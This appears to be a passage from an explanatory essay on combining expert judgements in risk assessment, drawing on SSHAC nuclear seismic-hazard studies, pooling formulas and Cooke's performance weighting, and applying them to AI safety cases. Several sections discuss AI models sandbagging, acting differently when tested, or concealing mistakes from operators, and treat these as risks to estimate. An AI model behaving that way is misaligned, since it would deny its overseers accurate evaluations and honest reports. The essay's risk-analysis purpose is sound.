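Suppose a region's records show one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. If b is 0.8, then a must be 2.2, and if b is 1.2, then a must be 3.8. Both pairs fit the records, and their predictions for magnitude 7 or more average about 0.0002 per year. An analyst who treats a and b as independent will also combine an a of 3.8 with a b of 0.8, which implies four earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more every year, forty times the recorded rate. If the analyst weights all four combinations equally, the average rate for magnitude 7 or more rises about nineteenfold. This error can occur even if no expert believes the impossible pair, so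 looking for outlying experts would not reveal it.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, which began work in 1993. Some sponsors wanted it to settle the difference between the two studies, but the members decided that they would do more good by recommending a better method. The method had to stop an outlying expert from unreasonably driving the mean, without letting anyone exclude an interpretation because they disliked the result. In their 1997 guidance, the members therefore asked experts to evaluate everything that the wider technical community had proposed and then build a model of what the evidence could support, rather than report only their own opinions.

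### How a SSHAC study works

The NRC has since revised the procedure twice, most recently in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213, 2018), which it wants all new studies to follow. A study has two technical stages. In the evaluation stage, a team considers all the data, models and methods that could matter at the site and judges their quality. In the integration stage, the team combines those that pass the evaluation into a distribution that represents the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations.

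The procedure separates the roles of resource expert, proponent expert and evaluator. A resource expert presents data impartially and explains how they were collected and what their limits are. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and defends it against challenge. Evaluators test what both say, and in most studies they also do the integration, as a "technical integration team".

One person may temporarily switch roles, as long as everyone present knows. In a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository, the organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent". The NRC reports that evaluators who acted as proponents have sometimes pointed out weaknesses in their own models, or even suggested that the team not use them.

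In a full study the work runs roughly as follows:

1. The sponsor, usually the plant's operator, chooses the level of the study. The project manager draws up a plan, and a peer review panel checks it, including the choice of team members.
2. At the first workshop, the team and the resource experts identify the questions that affect the hazard most and the data available on each. The sponsor may pay for new measurements if there are serious gaps.
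3. At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present their cases and the team challenges them.
4. The team builds a preliminary model in a series of working meetings, and a hazard analyst calculates how much each part of it affects the result.
5. At the third workshop, the peer review panel questions the team about the preliminary model.
6. The team revises the model, briefs the panel on the final version and has the analyst run the last calculations.
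7. The panel reviews the draft report. When the final report is out, it writes a closure letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical decisions.

The NRC calls the panel "participatory" because it follows the project from the start. A reviewer who sees only the finished report may find a fault that the team can repair only by repeating most of the study. The panel's members judge whether the team considered all the relevant work and gave adequate reasons for its choices. They don't have to agree with the model, and they have to resist being drawn into making the team's choices themselves.

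By the end, every member of the integration team must be able and willing to defend the whole distribution, including the branches they find least likely. The NRC calls this intellectual ownership. It prevents members from taking responsibility only for their own estimates and leaving nobody responsible for the total, a common problem in expert panels. The sponsor owns the report as property but may not intervene in the technical work.

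There are four levels of study, and the minimum numbers of people and meetings rise with the level.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Peer review panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none, beyond reading their work | About two people |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations or correspondence | Two or more people |
| 3 | One or more teams, each with at least five members | Three workshops | About four to seven people |
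| 4 | Panels of separate experts or small expert teams, led by a facilitator | Three workshops | About four to seven people |

Cost and effort increase most between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 3, the team develops a single model through debate. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate model, and the facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. The facilitator should give an expert's model little or no weight only if that expert refuses to act as an impartial evaluator and attempts to correct this have failed. The NRC has equal confidence in Levels 3 and 4, and most nuclear studies now use Level 3 because it is easier to run. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC asked American operators to reassess their earthquake hazards, and every US nuclear plant is now covered by a Level 3 study.

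A sponsor chooses the level based on the plant's importance to safety, the complexity of the science, the degree of public concern, and the time and money available. The last factor is contentious even within the NRC. In its *Staff Comments on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME)/American Nuclear Society* rules for seismic risk studies, officials asked for the removal of a line that let available resources influence the level of analysis, because a reader might take it as an excuse to ignore a safety issue. An AI developer with a launch date might use a lack of time as the same excuse.

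### What happens to a minority model

The team records its conclusions in a logic tree, a diagram of alternative models and parameter values in which each branch has a weight. The weights at every fork add up to 1, and the weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it.

In an invented example, a plant stands near a fault that may be active. The team gives a weight of 0.25 to "active" and 0.75 to "inactive". It then considers three ground-motion models. Models A and B have many supporters, while model C, which predicts much stronger shaking, has only one. For now, the team gives A and B weights of 0.4 each and C 0.2. For each path, the right-hand column shows how many times in a million years the shaking would exceed what the plant is built to withstand if everything on that path were true.

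| Fault | Ground-motion model | Weight of the path | Events per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 40 |
| Inactive | B | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 80 |
| Inactive | C | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 800 |
| Active | A | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 200 |
| Active | B | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 400 |
| Active | C | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 4,000 |

The weighted mean frequency is 416 events per million years. If the decision threshold is 200, the site fails because of model C, so the result depends on how the team treats C.

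Only one person argues for C, but that is not a reason to drop it. The team has to ask whether C fits the recordings of past earthquakes, whether those recordings come from similar rock, what the model assumes, and how its proponent answered the objections at the second workshop. The answers could lead to any of three outcomes.

| Decision on model C | Weights of A, B and C | Mean, events per million years | What the team must write down |
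|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a serious alternative | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 416 | The evidence for C, its assumptions and the reason for its weight |
| Keep it at a low weight | 0.475, 0.475, 0.05 | 194 | Why C is credible at all, and what makes it less suitable for this site than A or B |
| Exclude it | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 120 | What C claims, and the technical reason for leaving it out |

The team would be right to give C a low weight if C performs well elsewhere but is based on recordings from a different kind of crust. It would be right to exclude C if C contradicts good recordings from the region or depends on a mistake that its proponent cannot repair. Even if the team excludes C, it has to publish its reasons, so that readers who disagree can see what it rejected and why.

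The NRC forbids one tempting compromise. A team that considers C indefensible must not give it a token weight in order to look inclusive. Such a weight would misrepresent the team's judgement and make the calculation longer, and it could also have effects that nobody intended. In the example, C has a weight of only 0.05 in the second row, but it supplies 80 of the 194 events, or 41 per cent of the mean. (The median is 80 in all three rows, so a reader who saw only the median would not notice that the team had argued about C at all.)

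Teams can also make the distribution too narrow. People tend to underestimate how much they don't know, and the published models may all leave out the same possibilities. The team is therefore free to build new models. When the Canadian electricity company BC Hydro commissioned a study of British Columbia, the team found the existing ground-motion equations for one type of earthquake inadequate, so it developed a new equation and added branches for its uncertainty.

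Because the result depends so much on one weight, a team might be tempted to choose a weight that lets the site pass. This can happen without dishonesty if the evaluators know the desired answer and start from it. The NRC recommends that analysts present early results relative to a base case, so that the team can see that C multiplies the hazard several times over without seeing whether the site passes. If the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design with a fixed earthquake rating, the evaluators should not see the actual hazard figures midway through the project.

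No quantitative test can show that a team has captured the centre, body and range correctly. The NRC admits this and points out that nobody would need a SSHAC study if such a test existed. Confidence in the result has to come from the procedure and the peer review panel. This is a limitation, since a team could follow every step and still miss something the entire field has overlooked. The regulator can also still reject a study that fully follows the guidance.

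### From the informed community to defensible interpretations

The 1997 committee described the goal differently, saying that a study should represent the centre, body and range of the views that the "informed technical community" would hold if its members had carried out the study themselves. "Informed" experts were those who had seen the whole project database and taken part in all the discussions. Almost nobody outside the project met that condition, so the team had to imagine what hundreds of colleagues would think if they had gone through the same process.

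Many readers overlooked the special meaning and took the word to mean "well qualified", so they concluded that a SSHAC study was a kind of opinion poll. The NRC therefore replaced the phrase with "technically defensible interpretations" in its 2012 guidelines. The team still has to consider the whole community's work during evaluation, but its final distribution represents what the evidence can support.

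The NRC gives two reasons not to use a poll. People who answer a survey haven't examined the project's data or heard the arguments against their own position. A poll also collects opinions, whereas the study needs judgements, by which the NRC means conclusions supported by a line of reasoning from the evidence. A model's popularity can still play some part, and the 2012 guidelines mention that talking to outside specialists helps a team gauge how much support each alternative has. But the team has to justify each model's weight on technical grounds, and a model with only one proponent can receive a high weight if that person has good data.

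The change also affects how a sponsor chooses experts. A poll needs a large and balanced sample because its result depends on whom the organisers ask. In a SSHAC study, all the evaluators estimate the same thing, and the NRC expects any suitably qualified group to arrive at much the same distribution.

There is little evidence that a different panel would reach the same estimates. In 1996 a panel assessed the chance that a volcano would disrupt the Yucca Mountain repository, and in 2008 a second panel repeated the work with extensive new data and methods. The centre, body and range of the two panels' estimates were very similar. However, six of the eight people on the second panel had also served on the first, so the comparison shows only that the estimates were stable over twelve years.

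There is better evidence that the discussions remove disagreements that have no substance. The NRC sponsored a trial of the method, published in 2002, on earthquake sources around two nuclear plants in the south-eastern United States. The experts arrived with fairly different maps of the zones where earthquakes start. After reviewing the data together, they combined their maps into one that included everyone's views and marked the remaining uncertainty, although the facilitator did not require them to agree. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from different ways of drawing the same thing.

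The published result resembles an aggregate because it is a single distribution with a mean that anyone can compute. It differs from the average of a panel's answers because the team weights models rather than people and has already removed whatever it could not defend. A plain range report could list the results of A, B and C and leave the reader to choose, but a SSHAC team has to commit to weights.

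Readers can still recover most of what a range report would give them, because the report documents every branch and the analysts calculate how much each one affects the hazard. A regulator who trusts only model C can look up that branch and find 800 or 4,000 events per million years. However, a Level 3 report does not show what each member thought, because the team merges the members' individual assessments into a common tree during the working meetings. A Level 4 report keeps the separate trees, which is one reason to prefer it where outsiders may suspect that a team has persuaded its minority to give up their views.

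### The Swiss study and Klügel's objection

PEGASOS, the first SSHAC Level 4 hazard study outside the United States, covered Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites. The Swiss nuclear regulator had asked the plant operators for the study, and NAGRA, the national cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, managed it. Four teams of three experts worked on earthquake sources, five individual experts worked on ground motion, and four others worked on site response, which is how the soil and rock under a plant change the shaking. The project finished in 2004, and the regulator accepted the results.

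The mean hazards were higher than those from studies about fifteen years earlier. Jens-Uwe Klügel argued the operators' case against the method in a 2005 paper, attributing the increase to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". On this view, a SSHAC study adds the disagreements between experts to each expert's own uncertainty and reports the total as if it were a property of the ground.

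The objection has some basis in arithmetic, because disagreement between experts adds to the variance of their combined forecast. An equally weighted combination is at least as wide as the average member's distribution, and wider whenever the members disagree. Extra width in the upper tail also raises the mean, as model C does in the example. If some of the disagreement comes from misunderstanding, or from models that should have been excluded, the reported hazard will be too high.

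But a wide distribution is correct if people know that little, and an older study's figure may be low only because its analysts left something out. NAGRA examined the older Swiss studies in detail and traced most of the increase to two mistakes in them. One was a plain calculation error. The other involved natural variability in ground motion. Two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance can shake a site very differently, and the older studies treated this variability inappropriately.

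Accounting for this variability can raise the calculated hazard from zero to a level that matters, even when no experts disagree. Suppose that a certain type of earthquake produces median shaking of 0.1 g at the site, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the plant can withstand 0.3 g. Analysts who use only the median will conclude that such earthquakes never exceed the limit. But if the natural logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.6, a fairly typical value, then 0.3 g is 1.83 standard deviations above the median, and about 3 per cent of these earthquakes exceed it.

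Roger Musson and colleagues published a reply to Klügel in the same year, and the NRC considers that they refuted him. The NRC is not neutral, since it sponsored the SSHAC guidance and uses it in licensing. NAGRA was also defending a project it had run, while the operators had an interest in a lower figure. Even so, anyone with the old calculations can check NAGRA's finding by correcting the two faults and seeing how much of the gap remains. The finding explains most of the increase but does not settle whether disagreement between experts inflated the rest.

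The project had faults. The site-response experts had to judge how the ground beneath the plants would behave in an earthquake and what it was made of, though drilling and measurement could have answered much of the second question. The NRC concludes that a sponsor should never use experts to guess at something it could reasonably measure. The peer review also caused trouble because the regulator had hired the panel, which reported to it and not to the project's management. As a result, the operators followed the work less closely than they might have. The NRC now advises sponsors to attend the workshops as observers.

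In 2008 the operators' association, Swissnuclear, began a refinement project to use new measurements of the ground at the four sites, newer ground-motion models and an updated earthquake catalogue. Although Swissnuclear had complained about accumulating uncertainties, it kept the SSHAC method and chose to reduce the uncertainties with data instead of returning to the older approach.

### What would carry over to AI

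The separation of roles would transfer easily. On the panel of eight, the two specialists who suspect that the model held back would act as proponents and present their evidence. Someone who believes the prompting was thorough would do the same for the other side, and people with no stake in either theory would evaluate both. Currently, all eight act as both proponents and evaluators.

A logic tree would also show how much weight the panel's average gives to the theory that the model held back. The tree would have two branches, "the model held back" and "the model did its best". The specialists who favour the first put the risk at 25 per cent on average, and those who favour the second put it at 1.6 per cent. Giving the first branch a weight of 0.25 produces a mean of 7.4 per cent, which is the panel's average. Anyone who averages the eight answers has therefore given the theory a weight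 of one quarter because a quarter of the panel believes it. A SSHAC team would have to defend the weight with evidence about the model. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the release fails if the weight is above about 0.15, so evaluators should spend their time on estimating the weight.

AI safety teams would find it much harder than seismologists do to justify their decisions about which views are technically defensible. A team that doubts a ground-motion model can compare it with recordings from many earthquakes, and rival proponents accept the recordings even when they disagree about the implications. AI safety teams have no comparable shared record of whether models hid abilities during tests, and evidence from one model may not apply to its successor. Seismologists also don't have to worry that a fault will behave differently because someone is studying it, which is the very concern with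 AI models.

Everyone on a SSHAC team works from the same complete database, but an AI developer holds much of the evidence about its model, such as transcripts of the model's reasoning and records of its training. A developer that wants to use this method has to give its evaluators the same material that its own staff see.

The rule on exclusion needs particular care where data are scarce. The 1997 committee worried about outlying interpretations "not well supported by logic or data". In seismology, an interpretation without data usually has a better-supported rival, but in AI, the claim that a model did its best may have no more direct evidence than the claim that it held back. A team that excluded only the minority view for lack of data would be applying the test to one side. It would be safer to exclude a view only when an observation contradicts it or its reasoning contains an error,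 and to keep the rest with weights that the team explains.

Time is the most practical obstacle. The Level 3 study that replaced the two 1980s source models for the central and eastern United States ran from September 2008 to December 2011, and a developer may release several models in that time. But that study also suggests a solution. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI funded it jointly so that nobody would have to choose between rival results again. It covered the whole region, and an operator can now adapt it to one site with a smaller Level 2 study. AI developers could likewise jointly fund one thorough study of when models underperform on purpose and how testers can detect it. Each developer would then need only a short study for a new model, with a few evaluators and at least two reviewers involved from the start.

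## Combining expert views into one estimate

A SSHAC team can spend years deciding how much weight each model deserves. A developer with less time may instead ask several experts for a probability and combine their answers with a formula. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability that an AI system that helps run a power grid will cause a serious failure. Their estimates are 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.01, and the developer's decision threshold is 0.001. Four of the estimates are at most a tenth of the threshold, and the fifth is ten times the threshold.

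### Three formulas and their assumptions

The weighted arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the probability given by expert i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, the result is 0.00203. The formula makes most sense if one of the experts understands the system correctly and nobody knows which one. Each weight is then the probability that this expert is the one who is right, and the linear pool follows from the ordinary rules of probability. A developer who uses equal weights is assuming a one-in-five chance that the fifth expert is right.

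The weighted geometric mean multiplies the estimates instead of adding them:

G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

The geometric mean of the five experts' estimates is 0.0000786. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the estimates, so one that is a hundred times too high cancels one that is a hundred times too low. This method suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity and are equally likely to be too high or too low.

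The geometric mean has a technical flaw. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of two experts whose estimates are 0.01 and 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.0995, but the geometric mean of their probabilities that the event will not happen is also 0.0995, and the two should add up to 1. The logarithmic pool corrects this by rescaling:

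L = G / (G + H)

where H is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event will not happen. For 0.01 and 0.99 it gives 0.5. For the five experts it gives 0.0000788, so the correction hardly matters when the event is rare.

The logarithmic pool also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose the experts agree that a worrying test result multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the experts update their estimates before the developer combines them or the developer updates the combined estimate. The linear pool gives 0.0186 if the experts update first and 0.0199 if the developer updates the combined estimate. But a single expert who answers "zero" makes the logarithmic pool zero, unless another expert is certain of failure, in which case the formula is undefined.

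The median is the middle estimate, 0.00003. Using it requires no assumption about the size of any expert's error, but it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from the middle.

| Rule | Result | Against the threshold of 0.001 | Result if the fifth expert had answered 0.9 | Result if the first expert had answered one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.00203 | Fails | 0.18 | 0.00203 |
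| Logarithmic pool | 0.0000788 | Passes | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| Median | 0.00003 | Passes | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

Experts often give a whole distribution, and analysts can combine distributions in the same ways. A common shortcut is to average the experts' percentiles. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a model will cross a red line in 4 to 8 months and another is 90 per cent sure of 16 to 20 months, averaging gives a range of 10 to 14 months, which both experts consider unlikely. A linear pool would keep most of the probability in the two original ranges. Colson and Cooke report that averaged percentiles did badly against known answers from 33 elicitation studies. In 18 of the studies, the averaged ranges missed the answers so often that a statistical test rejected them at the 5 per cent level.

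### Why the choice of formula is a safety decision

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 98.5 per cent of the arithmetic mean and is the only reason the system fails under that rule. The system would pass if the fifth expert's weight were below about 0.097 and the other four shared the rest equally. The developer therefore has to decide whether there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the fifth expert is right. Under the logarithmic pool or the median, the system passes without anyone having to consider that question.

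The rules also prevent different mistakes. The arithmetic mean can let one badly reasoned high estimate block a safe system. With the logarithmic pool, the system passes even if the fifth expert is 90 per cent sure of a failure within the year, and one absurdly confident low estimate can cut the result by a factor of 25. If an unnecessary delay costs money and a wrong approval kills people, the developer has a reason to prefer the mean. The mean also corresponds to expected harm if each expert has a one-in-five chance of being right. In that case, a thousand unrelated decisions like this one would lead to about two serious failures a year, while somebody who relied on the median would expect one in about 33 years.

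The other two rules can be better when the experts agree on how the system works and the fifth has misplaced a decimal point, because under the mean that one error could decide the result. But the developer can ask the fifth expert to check the figure, and should do so before using a formula that hides it.

A developer who calculates all three results first can choose the most convenient one. The safety case should therefore state the rule for combining estimates, and the reason for it, before anyone collects them. Whoever sets the threshold should also specify which rule it applies to, since a limit of 0.001 on the median is far more lenient than the same limit on the mean when one expert's estimate is much higher than the others. The NRC, for example, generally compares mean values with its numerical risk guidelines.

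### Equal weights and the reactor risk study

The best-known use of equal weights is NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Nobody could observe how a containment building would behave while a reactor core melted, and computer models left many questions open, so the NRC asked panels of specialists for probability distributions for the uncertain quantities. Analysts averaged each panel's distributions with equal weights, then ran samples from the averages through models of the accident. Reviewers had criticised the study's 1987 draft for using expert judgement informally. The supporting volumes of the final study printed the individual judgements and the reasons for them.

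The NRC kept some estimates separate instead of averaging them. For earthquake risk at two of the plants, it calculated the results once with Livermore's hazard estimates and once with EPRI's, and published both.

Equal weights are simple, and nobody has to rank colleagues or defend a low score. Once the panel is in place, organisers also cannot reduce the influence of an expert they find inconvenient. But the choice of panel largely determines the weights. If the developer had invited six more experts whose estimates averaged the same as the first four, the arithmetic mean would have fallen to 0.00094 and the system would have passed, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

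Equal weights also overstate the evidence when experts share their sources. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* lists dependence between forecasters as one of the main obstacles to combining their judgements. If the four low estimates all rely on the same laboratory test, it may be fairer to count them as one view and the fifth as another. The arithmetic mean then rises to 0.005 and the geometric mean to 0.0005. The same problem arises when experts have the same training or employer.

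### Weighting experts by their performance

The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that experts should be weighted by their measured performance. In Cooke's method, which he calls the Classical Model, each expert answers the questions of interest and some calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later.

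For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The analyst measures how far the expert's record differs from those shares:

I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / qₖ)

where sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k and qₖ is the expected share. For N questions, the analyst compares 2NI with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The "statistical accuracy" score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least this poor by bad luck.

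Suppose two experts answer the same ten questions. The numbers of true answers that fall in each of expert A's four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1, and for expert B they are 3, 2, 2 and 3. A scores 0.83 for calibration. B scores 0.0018, with six of the ten true answers outside B's 90 per cent ranges.

Experts could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is how concentrated each distribution is compared with a broad reference distribution. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the accuracy and informativeness scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. Even if B's answers are twice as informative as A's, A receives more than 200 times B's weight, provided that B's accuracy meets the cut-off.

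#### The test by Colson and Cooke

Experts usually answer questions for which no data will exist for years, so researchers can seldom check the final forecasts. Colson and Cooke instead used the calibration questions from 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study, but this was an easy test because the combined forecasts were scored on the same questions used to set the weights.

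The harder test used about 80 per cent of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to score the forecasts. It averaged the scores over every possible split. In a study with ten questions, for instance, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods did not differ, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 1 in 1,000. The typical advantage was smaller than in the easy test. The geometric mean of the ratio of the two methods' combined scores was 1.44, down from 3.36, and the ratio ranged from 0.44 in the worst study to about 7.5 in the best.

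The combined score hides a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness that matters for safety cases. On the held-out questions, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but had only about 75 per cent of their statistical accuracy. Their combined scores were higher mainly because their ranges were narrower. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since individual experts' accuracy scores commonly differ by several orders of magnitude. A board that wants to know how bad things could be may still prefer the wider, more accurate forecast that equal weights produce.

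#### Criticisms and further tests

Cooke invented the method, so independent tests matter more, but their results conflict. Robert Clemen left out one calibration question at a time in 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in 9, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from the published scores for the same studies, and that nobody is known to have checked their code against the standard software.

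They also argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, two experts might put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and the record might have as many heads as tails. The experts deserve equal weights, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the tester holds out one tail, the remaining record has an extra head. A simple weighting by likelihood then gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. Holding out a head lowers the combined probability of heads in the same way. Holding out two questions in ten probably leaves some of this bias. If so, Colson and Cooke's result understates the advantage of performance weights.

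The largest cross-validation Colson and Cooke discuss, by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, tried nearly every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke combined 40 of those studies with 33 of their own and found that, averaged over all training-set sizes, performance weights did better in 54 of the 73. In a later paper, *Expert Elicitation: Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts' Judgments* (2018), they report that fewer than one-third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a strong reason to test experts, whichever weights the developer uses. Performance weights gained most where the panel included at least one accurate expert, so the method helps less when a panel has none.

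### What could AI experts be tested on?

An AI developer could write calibration questions about matters that its own staff will soon know:

- How many of the 200 laboratory questions will a new version of the model answer correctly?
- How many hours will a red team need to get past a new safeguard?
- How much will three months of better prompting raise the model's score?
- Which of ten models did somebody secretly train to underperform?

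The last question resembles the one that divided the panel of eight. The developer can create as many such models as its budget allows, and an expert who can't identify them from transcripts should have little influence on an estimate of whether the real model held back.

None of these questions tests whether an expert can estimate the yearly probability of an unprecedented failure. Performance weighting relies on the assumption that skill on the calibration questions carries over to the question of interest. Granger Morgan gives a reason to doubt this in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), where he warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Many AI risks depend on what attackers, users and companies decide to do.

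Running the system would take too long to settle the matter. Suppose the developer gives the five experts equal starting weights and updates the weights after every year without a serious failure. If the failure rate is constant, the system has to run for 85 years before the weighted mean falls below 0.001. The developer could instead watch 85 copies for one year, but copies of one AI model tend to share faults, so their records are not independent.

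Performance weights may also be too unstable to decide a close case. Colson and Cooke note that removing one calibration question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. If such a change cut the fifth expert's weight to a third of each colleague's, from 0.2 to 0.077, the mean would fall to 0.0008 and the system would pass because of one question on a different subject. Calibration questions are still useful for finding overconfident experts and giving them practice, but a developer who uses them to set weights should also publish the result with equal weights.

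### The case for a single figure

A board that receives five estimates still has to approve the system or refuse it. Approving it implies giving the fifth expert's view less than about a tenth of the weight, and refusing it implies giving that view more. If the board states its formula for combining the estimates, a reviewer can see this judgement and challenge it. If the board says only that it "takes all views into account", the reviewer may not see the judgement, and the board may not realise it has made one.

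There is also a mathematical argument for averaging. For an event that either happens (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), the squared error of the mean estimate p̄ satisfies

(p̄ − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term is the spread of the estimates and cannot be negative. Whenever the experts disagree, the mean therefore has a smaller squared error than the experts have on average, whatever the true value is. It may still do worse than the best expert, but a developer rarely knows in advance who that is. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that people consult several experts to obtain as much information as possible, and following only one expert discards the information from the others.

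Many safety decisions also need a number for comparison. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule as an example of what quantified risk makes possible. It adds that a numerical forecast is much easier to check against later events than a prediction that harm will rise "significantly".

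Risk analysts also often need one distribution to use as an input to a larger model. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on medical forecasting, explains that an expert's estimate may be one of several uncertain inputs. If a safety case has six uncertain inputs and five views on each, trying every combination means running the model 15,625 times, which would produce more results than most boards would read.

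### The objection that experts use different causal models

These arguments work best when the experts agree on how the system could fail and disagree only about the numbers. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, objected that experts often work from different models of the world. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right, so weighting views by how many experts hold them has no scientific basis. Keith proposed examining whether the disagreement changes the decision instead.

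Morgan generally prefers displaying the range of judgements to combining them. He says that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgement. He also points out that organisers usually choose experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a representative sample. A view with few supporters may then have as many experts on the panel as the prevailing view, so the average may give both equal weight.

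On the grid panel, the first four experts may expect failures to come from independent software faults that operators can correct. The fifth may think the system could learn to conceal its mistakes from the operators. The mean of 0.002 is far too high if the first theory is right and five times too low if the second is right, and it doesn't show an engineer what to fix. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, makes a suggestion similar to Keith's, that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought and that analysts may do better to study how each one affects the assessment.

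Morgan warns most firmly against combining the experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, in which changes in the output are not proportional to changes in the input. Suppose the number of successful cyberattacks a year is the number of attempts times the chance of success. One expert expects 100 attempts with a 1 per cent chance each, and another expects 10 attempts with a 10 per cent chance, so both expect one successful attack. If an analyst averages the inputs first, they become 55 attempts with a 5.5 per cent chance, and the model predicts about three successful attacks, three times what either expert expects. The Livermore study's separate treatment of a and b caused the same kind of error. The analyst can avoid it by running the model separately with each expert's inputs and combining only the outputs.

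A board has to combine the experts' views only when they lead to different decisions and no option is acceptable under all of them. The usual reply to Keith and Morgan, that someone must combine the views eventually because a board cannot half-approve a system, is true only in that case. If all five estimates were below the threshold, the board could approve the system without a pooled figure. Otherwise, it might still find an option that satisfies everyone, such as letting the system advise human operators for a year without controlling any equipment. A sensible order is to test the decision against each expert's view, look for an option that works under all of them, and combine the views only if none exists. At that point, the weight on the fifth expert's theory is an explicit choice, and the board can ask for evidence about it.

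### A cyber risk model built on expert estimates

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed recent attempt to turn elicited estimates into a quantitative AI risk model. It began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked scores on one cybersecurity benchmark to one factor in a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then built nine models of different attacks. Each model calculates

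expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

first for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and then for AI systems of increasing ability. A system's ability is the hardest task it can complete on a benchmark.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks by capable criminals on small and medium-sized companies. The model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers would contain 50 estimates, but to save effort the team left out factors that were already close to certain. The experts followed the IDEA protocol. For each estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range.

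To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one of the nine experts at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is a linear pool with equal weights. The method avoids the error in the attempts example because all the values in a draw come from the same expert.

#### How the model displays the spread

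Murray and colleagues show the mean risk as a bar, scaled as a multiple of the mean risk without AI, and the middle half of the simulated results as a line. In the ransomware model, the top of the bar is above the line, so the mean is higher than three-quarters of the results. The five grid experts' estimates follow the same pattern, with the middle half running from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and the mean about twenty times the upper end.

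A careful reader can see from the chart that a minority of very high values determines the mean, but not whether those values come from one alarmed expert or from several who each allow for a small chance of disaster. If nine experts are weighted equally, the entire estimates of two of them could fall in the top quarter of the results, and the line would not show their views. Murray and colleagues also publish curves of the whole distribution and summarise the experts' reasons in an appendix, which helps, but a reader would still need each of the nine experts' results to find the source of the high mean.

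Experts in the study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and quantities have no such limit. Disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. One expert seems to have overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate a third as large, and another gave the same estimate for all five capability levels. Someone has to check the individual answers before combining them, because a formula would average answers like these with the rest.

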